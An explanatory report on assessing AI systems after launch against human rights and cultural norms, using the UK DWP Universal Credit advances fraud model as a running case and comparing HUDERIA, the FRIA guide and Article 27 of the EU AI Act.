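# Assessing AI systems in use against human rights and cultural values, and correcting the harm they do

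## What is assessed, by whom, and why after launch

Assessing an AI system in use against human rights and cultural values means checking how its decisions and outputs affect people, then changing, restricting or withdrawing it where it does harm. The practice combines human rights law, auditing and routine software monitoring. It covers systems that score or sort people, such as fraud models, and systems that generate text and images.

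Since 2021 the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used a machine learning model to screen requests for advances on Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people of working age. An advance is a repayable sum that supports a new claimant until the first regular payment. The model estimates how likely each request is to be fraudulent, and staff check the highest-scoring requests before any money is paid. According to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit*, DWP ran trials first and assessed their effect on equality, but had no plans to publish the trial results. DWP later analysed a full year of live use. Its *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) reports that the model sent requests from people aged 55 to 65 for checking 2.8 times as often as requests from people aged 35 to 44, yet the share in which staff confirmed fraud was only 0.58 times that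 of the younger group. The model also sent requests from non-UK nationals for checking 2.27 times as often as those from UK nationals.

Each of these figures is a disparity ratio, which is one group's rate of some outcome divided by a comparison group's rate. The figures need to be read together. Staff confirmed fraud in about the same share of referred requests for non-UK nationals as for UK nationals (a ratio of 0.97, within the range of chance). But if the model refers one group 2.27 times as often and is wrong equally often about both, that group also faces about 2.27 times as many needless checks per request. For the older group, the ratio of needless checks is higher than 2.8. If p is the share of referrals that staff confirm in the comparison group, the ratio is 2.8 × (1 − 0.58p) / (1 − p), or about four when p is one half. That value of p is only an illustration, since DWP gave ratios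 and not the underlying rates.

A needless check usually causes only a short delay, with a median of one day, but the people delayed have asked for money to pay their bills. DWP saw "minimal concerns of discrimination", kept the model running and promised to retrain it. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which oversees the rights of EU citizens in Britain, was also satisfied. *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) records that the IMA closed its inquiry in August 2026 after the department showed it that nationality is not a risk factor in the model. This is evidence against deliberate targeting, but it does not explain the 2.27, because other details of a claim can stand in for nationality, and the IMA's remit covers a narrower group than all non-UK nationals.

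### Why tests before launch do not settle the matter

Testing an AI system before launch means predicting how it will behave in use. Testers assume that the model will not change, that the people involved will resemble those in the test data, and that everyone will use the system as planned. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) argues that such tests are not enough for general-purpose systems, because they rest on assumptions about how users will behave and what they will use the system for. The tests still provide a baseline, but evaluation in live use can detect new uses and biases that they missed.

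A model usually changes after launch. DWP routinely retrains its model, according to its public transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, and a retrained model can treat a group differently from the version tested in the trials. An organisation that rents a model may not choose when it changes. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) therefore recommends, in its section on rights assessment, updating the assessment after any material change in the model, the provider or the context.

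The people a model assesses and the rules that apply to them can also change after launch. DWP's most extreme figure is for applicants aged 66 and over, whom the model referred 49 times as often as those aged 35 to 44. They made up only 0.1% of the data, and DWP rightly warns against relying on the figure. People of that age can get Universal Credit only through a partner or because they moved over from tax credits, an older benefit. DWP doesn't explain the gap, but a plausible cause is that the training data included hardly anyone like them. Engineers call such a mismatch between past and present data "distribution shift", and *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) lists it among the limits of testing before launch, along with feedback loops. A feedback loop could arise if staff checked only the requests the model flagged. They would find only the kinds of fraud it could already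 detect, and the next version, trained on those findings, would focus on them even more. DWP guards against this by adding a random sample of low-risk requests to those staff review, without telling them which ones the model picked.

The use of AI can also spread after launch. In July 2025 the advances model was the only machine learning model DWP was running at scale in live service. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that by November 2026 the department was testing another, to pick out Universal Credit claims for review. Staff would again make every decision. But an advance is a one-off loan, while a review can put a household's regular income at risk, so even perfect results on advances would be weak evidence about the newer use.

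Some harms appear only in aggregate. A 60-year-old claimant whose advance arrives a day late cannot know that this happens more often to people of 60 than to people of 40. Similarly, BSR, a consultancy that carries out human rights assessments for companies, writes in *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Impact Assessment* (2025) that one generated picture with a gender stereotype does little damage, but a tool that repeats the stereotype over time can do a good deal. To detect such harms, Dai, Raji and colleagues propose in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) to collect reports from individuals who feel that something went wrong and pool them until a pattern shows.

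A sound model can perform badly in live use because people use it wrongly, so an examiner has to determine whether the model or its use is at fault before anyone decides what to fix. Testing before launch is still needed, because by the time harm appears in data from live use, people have already suffered it.

### What each kind of assessment asks

The assessment covers the system in use: the model, the staff who act on its output, the rules they follow and the appeals process. Domino and Weedon (2026) object in *Who Is AI Risk For?* that much current discussion treats risk as a property of the model itself, which favours technical fixes over questions of rights, accountability and remedy.

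How an owner describes its system also affects what outsiders learn about it. In October 2026 an MP asked DWP how many claims AI had referred for investigation, and what the results were for each protected characteristic (a trait such as age, race or disability that British equality law covers). The department replied that it does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", and gave no rates (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). The advances model refers requests to staff for a check before payment, but the department apparently does not count that as an investigation.

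Four kinds of inquiry are easy to confuse, and the question behind each is the best way to keep them apart.

| Kind of inquiry | Question | Example for the advances model |
|---|---|---|
| Rights impact assessment | Whose rights does the system harm or threaten, how badly, and what should the owner do? | What does a delayed or refused advance do to a family without savings? |
| Audit | What does an independent examiner find in the system's data, behaviour or effects? | Does an outsider who reruns the analysis get the department's figures? |
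| Technical monitoring | Does the system still work as expected? | Has the share of correct referrals fallen? |
| Data protection assessment | Is this use of personal data necessary, and what risks does it create for people? | Does the model need every detail of the claim that it reads? |

DWP's fairness assessment is mostly a form of monitoring. It was not an audit, because the department examined itself. It relied on statistics and could measure only one of the nine protected characteristics in British law, age, because too few of the referred claimants had answered the optional equality questions. Trendall (2026) reports in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* that Amnesty International told MPs that DWP may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination". A rights impact assessment can help here, since an assessor can interview claimants and welfare advisers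 about matters that the database does not hold.

BSR describes the method as largely qualitative and no replacement for technical tests. It also noted in early 2025 that none of the many standalone AI assessments it and others had done for companies had been published in full, so outsiders have had little basis for judging them. Monitoring alone does not correct the problems it finds. According to UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning*, the National Audit Office reported some years into the model's use that DWP was running a weekly fairness analysis because of some evidence of bias towards older claimants. The skew by age was still there in 2024–25.

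### Who can see a harm and who can fix it

The provider of an AI system builds it or puts it on the market, and the deployer uses it in its own work. The owner is the organisation accountable for the system in use, whether it built the system or only uses it. Affected people are those whose lives the outputs affect, including people who never use the system. The advances model involves few organisations, because DWP runs the model itself and the transparency record lists no third party.

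BSR assessed Google's celebrity recognition tool, which finds famous faces in images and video, while Google was developing it. BSR's Lindsey Andersen described the work at a symposium whose proceedings include the National Academies' *How to Conduct a Human Rights Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Google was the provider, media and entertainment companies were the deployers, and the affected people were those whose faces were in the database. If a customer ran the tool on surveillance footage, the customer would know but Google might not, and an actor who received threats as a result might know only about the threats. Yet only Google could change the database and the terms of sale. It narrowed the definition of a celebrity, let celebrities opt out, limited the tool to professionally filmed media and screened customers before giving them access. Andersen thinks these steps lowered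 the risk significantly, but she was judging her own organization's advice.

Those who know about a harm and those who can fix it thus tend to be at opposite ends of the chain. Contracts can make this worse. The British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that large developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to deployers, who are often less powerful and less able to spot or prevent harm. An assessor therefore has to ask different people different questions. The interview guide in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) has questions for developers about how they measure performance in real use, for deployers about how they work out who benefits and who suffers, and for leaders about what would make them shut the system down.

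### The rights at stake and who owes what

The United Nations adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948 as a statement of principle. Two 1966 treaties gave it legal force for the states that join them: the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR) and the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (ICESCR). BSR's working list for assessors has 31 entries, but a few rights come up often with AI. In the table below, the examples for equality and privacy come from evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights, and those for expression and cultural life are risks that BSR identified in Google's tool. The other examples come from the advances model.

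| Right | Where it stands | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | Declaration, Article 7; ICCPR, Article 26 | Profiling of prisoners disproportionately affects Black and minority ethnic people |
| Privacy | Declaration, Article 12; ICCPR, Article 17 | Cameras scan and recognise faces in public places without consent |
| Expression | Declaration, Article 19; ICCPR, Article 19 | A government uses face recognition to censor content |
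| Social security | Declaration, Article 22; ICESCR, Article 9 | A fraud check holds up money that a new claimant needs for bills |
| Fair hearing | Declaration, Article 10; ICCPR, Article 14 | A claimant can appeal against a refusal but has no distinct process for challenging the model |
| Cultural life | Declaration, Article 27; ICESCR, Article 15 | A recognition tool favours some forms of cultural expression over others |

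These instruments address governments, but most AI providers are companies. The UN's 2011 *Guiding principles on business and human rights* deal with that gap in 31 principles under three headings. States have a duty to protect people against abuse by third parties, including companies. Companies have a responsibility to respect human rights, which means avoiding harm to those rights and dealing with any harm they are involved in. People who suffer harm must have access to remedy. The principles are not a treaty, but lawmakers increasingly build them into statutes, including the EU AI Act.

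A public body such as DWP differs from Google because it is part of the state. Under international law, states must "respect, protect and fulfil" human rights, in the words of the official commentary that the non-profit Shift publishes online. A department that buys a system from a company therefore has its own human rights obligations, which it cannot leave to its supplier.

Companies meet their responsibility through human rights due diligence, which the National Academies proceedings describe as an ongoing process. A company repeatedly assesses actual and possible harms, acts on the findings, checks whether the action worked, and communicates what it found and did. DWP's handling of the advances model can be compared with these four steps. The department assessed a year of referrals, decided to retrain the model, promised to repeat the analysis afterwards, and published its findings.

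The steps came slowly. In April 2026, nine months after the promise to retrain, Trendall found that the model was still in use and that details of the retraining were still to come. The department had published the transparency record with 17 fields redacted. Trendall also reported that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, which led a researcher at the Public Law Project, a legal charity, to question whether the tool was proportionate. The department's next account was DWP's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), which covered the model's effectiveness and went to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee that July, almost a year after the fairness assessment.

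An owner starting from nothing first chooses the rights and cultural norms to measure the system against. It then decides who will assess the system and when, and finds out which legal duties apply, such as the fundamental rights impact assessment that the EU AI Act requires of certain deployers. Next it looks for harm in the system's decisions and outputs and in what affected people report. It ranks the harms by severity, chooses a response, makes the correction and tests the system again. Finally, it remedies the harm the system has already done to people.

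## Choosing the standard: human rights and cultural norms

Treaties state rights in terms too general to test a system against. Article 9 of the ICESCR, for example, recognises everyone's right to social security in one sentence, which doesn't specify which figures an assessor should pull from a benefits database. To make a right testable, the assessor names it, states the interest it protects, describes how the system could interfere with that interest, and picks an observable indicator of whether the interference is happening.

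The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026), a non-binding method for assessing AI's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, has a useful starting list of rights. It covers 17 areas of concern, each with examples of AI risks and the relevant treaty articles. The list helps assessors who might otherwise think only of privacy and bias, but it also tempts them to tick boxes. *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025), by the European non-profit ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, calls that temptation dangerous. It says the assessment should inform the decision to deploy a system, which it can't do if the owner has already decided.

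### From a right to an indicator

The United Nations' *Human Rights Indicators*, a 2012 guide for tracking rights in whole countries, offers a method for the middle steps. It divides each right into "attributes", about four on average, that together cover the right's content without overlapping, and then assigns indicators to each attribute. The right to life, for example, has four attributes: arbitrary deprivation of life, disappearances, health and nutrition, and the death penalty. An assessor of a single AI system needs only the attributes that the system can affect.

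The right at stake in DWP's advances model is social security. The UN committee that monitors the ICESCR reads this as a right to adequate benefits that arrive on time, and accepts a suspension or reduction only on reasonable grounds, under national law and with due process. For someone who asks for an advance, the protected interest is having money for food and rent before the first regular payment. The model can interfere with that interest by delaying money for a person entitled to it, or by leading staff to refuse someone they would otherwise have paid. DWP's random sampling reduces the second risk. If either harm falls more heavily on one group, the right to equality is also at stake.

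For the last step, the United Nations guide distinguishes three types of indicator. Adapted from a country to this one model, they might look like this:

| Type | What it captures | Indicator for the advances model |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Commitments and rules | Does a published rule guarantee a human decision, reasons for a refusal and a way to contest it? |
| Process | The owner's continuing efforts | What share of complaints led to a correction, and how often does the model refer each group? |
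| Outcome | What people actually experience | What share of eligible applicants in each group waited more than three days, or got nothing? |

Most of what DWP has published belongs in the middle row. The median delay of one day is closer to measuring an outcome, but a median is a poor guide to this interest because the people who run out of food are probably among those who wait longest. The three-day limit in the table is only an example. The owner should agree the limit with claimants and welfare advisers before anyone looks at the results, because they know better how long a household without savings can manage.

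A fixed limit also guards against the common shortcut of comparing the system with something worse. The United Nations guide rejects rankings of countries partly because human rights are absolute standards, which relative benchmarks would dilute. Similarly, a model that delays fewer people than last year's version is an improvement, but that doesn't show that its owner respects the rights of the people it still delays.

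Systems that generate text may not make decisions that can be counted, so they need other indicators. Raman, Chabot and Popken (2025), in *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI*, developed some for newsrooms that use AI to write headlines. The right was access to information, the interest was a reader's ability to learn that a public claim is false, and the interference was a headline that repeats the claim uncorrected. Their test case was Donald Trump's false statement, in a September 2024 debate, that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating people's pets. They gave articles from 14 news outlets to five models, all of which are now old, and recorded whether each headline corrected the claim openly, by implication or not at all. Overall, 18.5% of headlines did not correct it, with rates ranging from 13.8% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 24.8% for Llama 4 Maverick.

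A further indicator seemed to reverse the order, but it covered only headlines that left the claim uncorrected, and Claude wrote few of these. Of those few, 72.8% named the ethnic group under attack, the highest rate of the five models, and Raman and colleagues criticise Claude for this. The share of all headlines is a better measure of harm, because readers see all of them. About 10% of all Claude's headlines both left the claim uncorrected and named the group. For Llama the figure is at least 13%, because every model named the group in at least 51.9% of the headlines that left the claim uncorrected. These comparisons should be treated with caution, because the keyword method that sorted the headlines matched human judgement only 79% of the time, and the gap between the best and worst models was 11 percentage points.

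An owner might want a language model to do this translation from right to indicator. Thais, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs*, tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 on realistic scenarios about the right to water. The models had to identify the issue, recall the rule, apply it and propose remedies. Their overall accuracy was around 50 to 57%, and on closed-form questions they were worst at detecting breaches of an obligation, the skill an assessor most needs. Flaws in the test may explain some of the errors, since experts' average ratings of the questions' accuracy ranged from 0.63 to 0.91. Newer models may do better, but for now a human rights lawyer should check whatever a model drafts.

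Thais and colleagues also left out the conclusion, the usual last step of legal analysis, partly because a short scenario rarely contains enough facts to establish a violation. Indicators have the same weakness. A bad figure is evidence that the system interferes with a right, but the interference is a violation only if the system's owner cannot justify it.

### When an owner may limit a right

Most rights allow some limits. Under Article 19 of the ICCPR, a state may restrict expression only by law, and only where this is necessary to protect other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, public health or morals. Article 4 of the ICESCR is looser. It requires a law, an aim of promoting "the general welfare in a democratic society", and respect for the nature of the right. Courts and UN bodies commonly work through four questions:

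- Does a law that people can find and understand permit the interference?
- Does the interference serve a legitimate aim?
- Is it necessary, or would something less intrusive work as well?
- Is it proportionate, so that the gain justifies the burden on those who bear it?

The second question is usually the easiest to pass. Preventing benefit fraud is plainly a legitimate aim, which UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics also requires. The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026) maps its indicators to that recommendation. Necessity is harder for DWP to show. The department would have to explain why it needs so many checks on older applicants that find so little fraud, and whether a simpler rule or random checks would do as well. Proportionality requires weighing the model's modest savings against the delays. A day's wait for most people may be proportionate even if a week's wait for a family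 without food is not. An assessor should therefore apply the test to each affected group separately, because a good average can hide a group for which the model fails.

Companies don't make laws, so the first question needs adapting for them. David Kaye, then the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of expression, proposed in 2018 that internet platforms hold their content rules to the standards of Article 19. For a company, the equivalent of a law is a published rule precise enough for users to predict what the system will do.

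Some rights are absolute. Nothing justifies torture or cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment, slavery, or interference with a person's freedom to hold a belief or opinion. These rights are easily confused with the longer list in Article 4 of the ICCPR, which names the rights that states may not suspend even in a public emergency. That list includes the right to life, recognition as a person before the law, and protection against retroactive criminal punishment. Some rights on that list can still be limited. For example, a state may never suspend freedom of religion or limit what people believe, but it may limit how they practise their religion, for instance to protect public health.

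A system that infers people's beliefs so that someone can punish them therefore fails without any weighing of competing interests. Persuasion is less clear. The Council of Europe notes some debate over what freedom of thought covers, and suggests that it could include protection from "impermissible alteration of thought". Raman and colleagues treat a generated headline that is more partisan than the original as a risk to this right. That is hard to reconcile with an absolute right, because newspapers slant headlines every day and few people would call each one a violation. A more workable approach is to assess ordinary slant under access to information and reserve freedom of thought for coercion, covert manipulation and punishment for belief.

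### Whose cultural norms count

Mantelero (2026), in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI*, ethics advice for EU-funded researchers, separates two questions: whether a system fits the ethical values of the communities where it is used, and whether it fits the rights of the individuals it affects. A system can meet either standard without meeting the other. One of Mantelero's examples is a companion robot that conveys values to children as it teaches them. Such a robot could suit most parents in a district and still violate the rights of a child from a religious minority by telling her that her family's faith is wrong.

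"Local values" can mean the norms of the majority, the norms of a minority or Indigenous people, or the views of people who disagree with their own community. International law treats these differently, and four texts matter most.

| Text | Who it protects | What it protects |
|---|---|---|
| ICCPR, Article 27 (1966, binding) | Members of ethnic, religious and linguistic minorities | Enjoying their culture, practising their religion and using their language with others of their group |
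| ICESCR, Article 15 (1966, binding) | Everyone | Taking part in cultural life, benefiting from science, and authors' interests in their own work |
| UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, Article 31 (2007, not binding) | Indigenous peoples | Maintaining, controlling, protecting and developing their heritage, traditional knowledge and cultural expressions, and the intellectual property in them |
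| UNESCO Universal Declaration on Cultural Diversity, Article 4 (2001, not binding) | Everyone, in particular minorities and Indigenous peoples | Cultural diversity, with a bar on invoking it to infringe human rights or limit their scope |

None of these texts gives a majority the right to impose its norms on other people. Its members have the same right as everyone else to take part in cultural life. Majority norms enter the law mainly through "public morals", one of the grounds on which a state may limit expression and some other rights. The Human Rights Committee, which monitors the ICCPR, has narrowed that ground. In its view, a limit that protects morals must not discriminate or rest on only one tradition.

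Minorities and Indigenous peoples have more specific claims. A public service chatbot that mocks a minority's rituals, or stops working when people write in their own language, raises a question under Article 27. Article 31 of the Indigenous declaration goes further, because it covers Indigenous peoples' control of their culture as well as respect for it. An image generator that reproduces a sacred design perfectly may do more harm than one that gets it wrong, if the people it belongs to never agreed. The assessor therefore has to ask whether the people's own representatives gave permission, and on what terms, rather than whether the image is accurate. HUDERIA's entry on culture would not prompt that question, because it cites Article 27 and Article 15 but omits the Indigenous declaration, and its examples of risk are mostly about intellectual property, unreliable data and research ethics.

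Members of a community also disagree with each other. Article 27 protects "persons belonging to" minorities, so each member holds the right and may assert it against the group's own leaders or against a state that claims to protect the group. Sandra Lovelace, a Maliseet woman, lost her legal status as an Indian under Canadian law because she married a non-Indian, though men who did the same kept theirs. Canada defended the law as a protection for the community. In 1981 the Human Rights Committee found that Canada had violated Article 27 by denying her the right to live on her people's reserve. Because members may disagree with their leaders, an owner cannot learn a community's norms from its elders or clergy alone.

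An average harm rating can hide a lot of disagreement. In *PLURIHARMS*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate the same 150 prompts for harm on a scale from 0 to 100, and opinions diverged most on prompts of middling to high harm. The raters' demographic and psychological traits explained only 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% once the analysis included combinations of traits. These figures are low partly because most of the variation was between prompts, which limits how much any trait could explain. Still, knowing which group a person belonged to was a weak guide to their judgement. Experience of toxic behaviour online stood out among the traits. People with more of it gave higher harm ratings, so an average dilutes the judgement of those who know the harm best. The study recruited individuals online, so it can't show how divided any particular community is, but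 it gives a reason to report the spread of opinion along with the average.

### Are human rights a Western standard?

An owner who applies UN treaties worldwide will hear the objection that they are Western. The American Anthropological Association raised it in 1947, before the Universal Declaration was adopted. In a statement drafted by Melville Herskovits, the association asked how such a declaration could apply to all human beings rather than merely express the values of Western Europe and America. Asian governments made a related point in their Bangkok Declaration of 1993, which stressed national and regional particularities. The legal scholar Makau Mutua argued in 2001 that human rights advocacy casts non-Western peoples as savages and victims, and the West as their saviour.

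The history supports the objection only in part. The United Nations had 58 members in 1948, and most of Africa was under colonial rule. But the Chinese diplomat P. C. Chang and the Lebanese philosopher Charles Malik were among the main drafters, and more than 170 states have since joined each of the two Covenants. Western governments have also been reluctant to accept some human rights instruments. The United States has never ratified the ICESCR, and the only votes against the Indigenous declaration in 2007 came from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, all of which later endorsed it. In 1999 the anthropologists' association itself adopted a declaration supporting human rights.

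Governments sign treaties, so signatures don't prove that their populations agree. But the origin of a norm is a poor test of it anyway. A more useful test is to ask who would lose if it were applied, and whether the people who reject it are the ones it protects or the ones it restrains. The objection is stronger when it concerns which rights are chosen and how they are interpreted. An American company might test its chatbot thoroughly for free expression and never consider social security or Indigenous control of knowledge. That would be a bias, and the company could correct it by using more of the treaties.

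The philosopher Charles Taylor offered a different reply in the 1990s, using John Rawls's idea of an overlapping consensus, in which people agree on a norm but disagree about the reasons for it. Taylor's example was Thailand, where reforming Buddhists supported human rights on the basis of non-violence, without adopting Western ideas about the individual. This approach works well for torture and slavery, which few traditions now defend, but it fails where people dispute the norm itself. In 2016 the UN Human Rights Council voted 23 to 18, with 6 abstentions, to appoint an independent expert on violence and discrimination based on sexual orientation and gender identity. Because there is no consensus on this norm, an owner has to base the protection of gay users on how the competent bodies interpret the treaties.

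In *Human Rights and Gender Violence* (2006), the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry described activists in Asia and the Pacific who put women's rights into local terms while keeping most of their substance. The United Nations guide takes a similar approach to measurement, with universal standards and indicators that suit the context. Merry also saw that this is difficult, because a right has to sound familiar to persuade people but has to challenge existing power to change anything. This suggests testing a local version of a right by whether the person with the least power can still claim the same protection. A rule about family dignity fails that test if it no longer lets a wife complain of violence.

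Merry's reply is the more useful of the two to an assessor because it identifies what can vary from place to place, such as wording, examples and indicators, and what cannot. But it doesn't settle what level of protection to require when people disagree about the right itself.

### Three rules for a conflict

Suppose a company runs a chatbot in a country where most people disapprove of homosexuality. A student asks whether it is wrong, and a frightened 17-year-old asks where to find help. Their rights to information, privacy and equality are at stake, and the Human Rights Committee has decided two relevant cases. In *Toonen v. Australia* (1994), it found that Tasmania's ban on sex between men violated the right to privacy, and it read the ICCPR's ban on sex discrimination as covering sexual orientation. In *Fedotova v. Russian Federation* (2012), it found that Russia had violated a woman's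 freedom of expression by fining her for posters near a school, one of which called homosexuality normal. The Committee's views carry authority but don't bind states as a court judgment does. HUDERIA lists sexual orientation as a protected characteristic but adds "as applicable in each state".

One rule makes rights a minimum and allows cultural adaptation above it. The chatbot would give both users accurate health and legal information, warn the teenager of any legal danger, protect what the teenager confides, and never suggest that gay people deserve less protection than others. Above that minimum, it could explain that most people in the country disapprove and why, and it could use the vocabulary of the local religion. This rule is consistent with UNESCO's ban on using cultural diversity as an argument against human rights. But someone has to decide what the minimum includes, and governments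 disagree about that in this case. The rule also doesn't settle questions above the minimum, such as whether the chatbot should offer a moral opinion at all. Finally, local law may forbid what the minimum requires. The UN Guiding Principles tell companies to obey local law and, where it conflicts with human rights, to look for ways to honour the principles behind those rights. The company then has to choose between leaving the market and staying, in which case it would restrict answers as narrowly as it can and tell users that it is doing so.

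Another rule is to follow the local majority's preference. The chatbot would then tell the student that homosexuality is wrong, and might refuse to help the teenager. The rule's appeal is that no foreign company decides what a society should believe. But rights exist largely to protect people who would lose a majority vote. Thais and colleagues draw the same contrast between aggregated preferences and legal obligations. It is also unclear which majority counts, since the country, the city and the chatbot's users may all differ. A national majority could override an Indigenous people's norms as easily as a gay teenager's rights. The people who ask about homosexuality are also not a random sample of the population; many probably ask because the answer affects their own lives.

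The remaining rule is to balance the interests case by case. The chatbot could give the student a comparison of moral and religious views, and give the teenager confidential sources of help without urging them to tell their family. This may produce the best answer in a single conversation, but it fails at scale because the model, rather than a person, has to weigh each case. The low scores that Thais and colleagues recorded are a reason not to trust it to do this unsupervised. Two teenagers with the same problem might get different answers, and an auditor would have no fixed standard for judging those answers. Unrestricted balancing also lets many people's mild offence outweigh one person's serious need.

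The rules fail in different cases, so an owner can use each for a limited purpose. The minimum should come first, as a written list of what the chatbot must and must not do, and the owner can test the system against it. Balancing should be part of the proportionality test, which staff can apply in advance to whole classes of questions about rights that allow limits. Majority preference can decide matters where no right is at stake, such as forms of address, holidays and the tone of a joke. If local law makes the minimum impossible to meet, a named person with the authority to withdraw the system should decide whether to withdraw it and record the reasons.

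## Setting up the cycle: people, timing and legal duties

After choosing a standard, an owner needs a procedure for checking the system against it, people to run the procedure, and dates for the checks. HUDERIA includes both a list of rights and a procedure, and its users may reorder the steps or apply only some of them. Outsiders therefore learn little from an owner's statement that it "followed HUDERIA" unless the owner also says which parts it used.

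### HUDERIA's four elements

In the April 2026 edition, the Council of Europe calls the first element context-based risk analysis, or COBRA. The team begins with desk research on what the system is for, what data it uses and whom it may affect. It then looks for risk factors, which are conditions that make harm more likely without necessarily causing it. These can lie in the setting, such as a benefits office with a history of discrimination, in how developers built the system, such as with training data that hardly includes older people, or in how staff use it, such as without training in what a score means. Next the team lists who could suffer which harms and makes a first estimate of how severe and likely each harm is. The last step is triage, where the team can stop if the system is unlikely to affect anyone's rights or if the owner drops it as incompatible with human rights.

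The second element is stakeholder engagement. The team identifies the groups at risk, considers what its members might miss because of their backgrounds, sets objectives, picks a method and carries it out. A team of salaried analysts, for instance, may not see why a one-day delay matters to a claimant without savings. Engagement is optional, but it is the element most likely to correct such a mistake.

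In the third element, the risk and impact assessment, the team works out how each harm it listed could come about, looks for harms it missed, and judges severity and probability again with better information. It also considers cumulative effects. For example, a claimant whose advance is late because of one model may also be waiting for a decision that depends on another. Assessing the two models separately would miss the combined delay.

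The fourth element is a mitigation plan, which sets out the measures against each harm, who is responsible for them, and how people can get a remedy. It also covers how to monitor whether the measures work.

An iterative review then repeats the process until the owner retires the system. A review may be called for by changes the owner makes, such as new data or a link to another system, or by outside changes, such as a new law or a shift in how people behave. A change in record-keeping can matter as much as a change in the model. If DWP told staff to record fewer doubtful cases as fraud, the advances model would immediately appear to get worse, and a version trained on the new records would learn a different definition of fraud.

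In HUDERIA, the Council of Europe lets users set the thresholds, triggers and monitoring arrangements, and decide how to combine severity and probability into a level of risk. It advises more frequent review where conditions change quickly but doesn't suggest an interval. This flexibility lets a small charity and a national ministry use the same method, but an owner could also review its system once in ten years and still claim to follow it. The guidance on roles and responsibilities was still unfinished when the April edition came out, with adoption planned for later in 2026.

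### Whether to use AI at all

During triage, the team also works through six "zero questions" about whether the benefits of using AI outweigh the risks. The Council of Europe wrote them mainly for systems that don't exist yet, but suggests returning to them when drawing up the mitigation plan, including for systems already in use. By then the owner can answer with evidence instead of forecasts. The table paraphrases the questions and applies them to the advances model.

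| Zero question | Evidence on the advances model |
|---|---|
| Would existing methods solve the problem as well, with less risk? | Staff already review a random sample of low-risk requests, so DWP could compare the fraud they find there with the fraud the model finds |
| Does the system meet the owner's needs? | It directly saved less than £5 million in three years |
| Are its effects fair across groups? | It referred applicants aged 55 to 65 2.8 times as often as those aged 35 to 44, but staff confirmed fraud in a smaller share of the referrals |
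| Is the data good enough? | People aged 66 and over made up 0.1% of it, and DWP could test only one of nine protected characteristics |
| Are there enough staff and money to control the risks? | Nine months after DWP promised to retrain the model, details were still to come |
| Could people misuse it or stretch it to other purposes? | An assessor would need to ask whether staff treat a high score as proof of fraud, and whether other teams use the scores |

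These answers make the case for keeping the model look modest, though they don't prove that DWP should withdraw it. People who have spent years building a system will find it hard to conclude that it was a mistake, so at least one person from outside the project should help answer the zero questions.

### How the FRIA guide differs

The guide by ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights covers much of the same ground in five phases. ECNL's *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments*, a training module for civil society groups, summarises them:

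1. Plan the assessment: decide when it happens, who does it, whom they consult and what resources they need.
2. Use scenarios to identify risks to rights, judge their severity and likelihood, and choose measures against them.
3. Decide whether to deploy the system given the risks that remain, and publish a summary.
4. Monitor the effects, check that the measures work, and update the assessment when circumstances change.
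5. Consult affected people, experts and civil society. This phase runs alongside all the others.

The two methods differ most on consultation. HUDERIA's users decide whether to consult anyone, while the guide's users consult people throughout. In the guide, the decision to deploy is also a separate phase, tied to publication. In HUDERIA, that decision is part of triage, before the full assessment, and publishing the findings is only one of several suggestions about engagement. An early decision to proceed can become permanent by default, even if the full assessment later reveals a serious problem.

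HUDERIA is better for finding risks. Its April 2026 edition includes long lists of risk factors with examples, and it covers harm to democracy and the rule of law, which an assessment of individual rights can miss. With its triage, owners can skip a full assessment for something like a tool that sorts meeting rooms. Owners can combine the two methods by following the guide's phases and using HUDERIA's lists in the first two phases. The guide suits public authorities in the EU better, because ECNL and the Danish Institute wrote it mainly for them and for the duty in Article 27 of the AI Act.

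### What Article 27 requires

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the current wording of the FRIA duty, with the EU's July 2026 changes marked up. The duty, set out in Article 27, covers public bodies, and private organisations that provide public services, when they use a system from Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses. The list includes decisions on benefits, education, jobs and migration. The duty also covers any deployer, public or private, that uses AI to assess people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Article 27 exempts systems for critical infrastructure.

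That leaves out many owners. A private retailer that uses AI to screen job applicants has a high-risk system but doesn't need a FRIA. A company whose general chatbot insults a religious minority doesn't need one either, unless the chatbot's use falls under Annex III and the company is a covered deployer. DWP isn't covered because it is British, but an EU benefits agency with a similar model almost certainly would be. Owners that aren't covered can still carry out a FRIA voluntarily.

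Before first using the system, the deployer must describe:

- the process in which it will use the system;
- how long and how often it will use it;
- the groups of people the system is likely to affect;
- the specific risks of harm to those groups, taking into account what the provider has disclosed;
- how human oversight will work;
- what it will do if the harm occurs, including its internal governance and complaints procedure.

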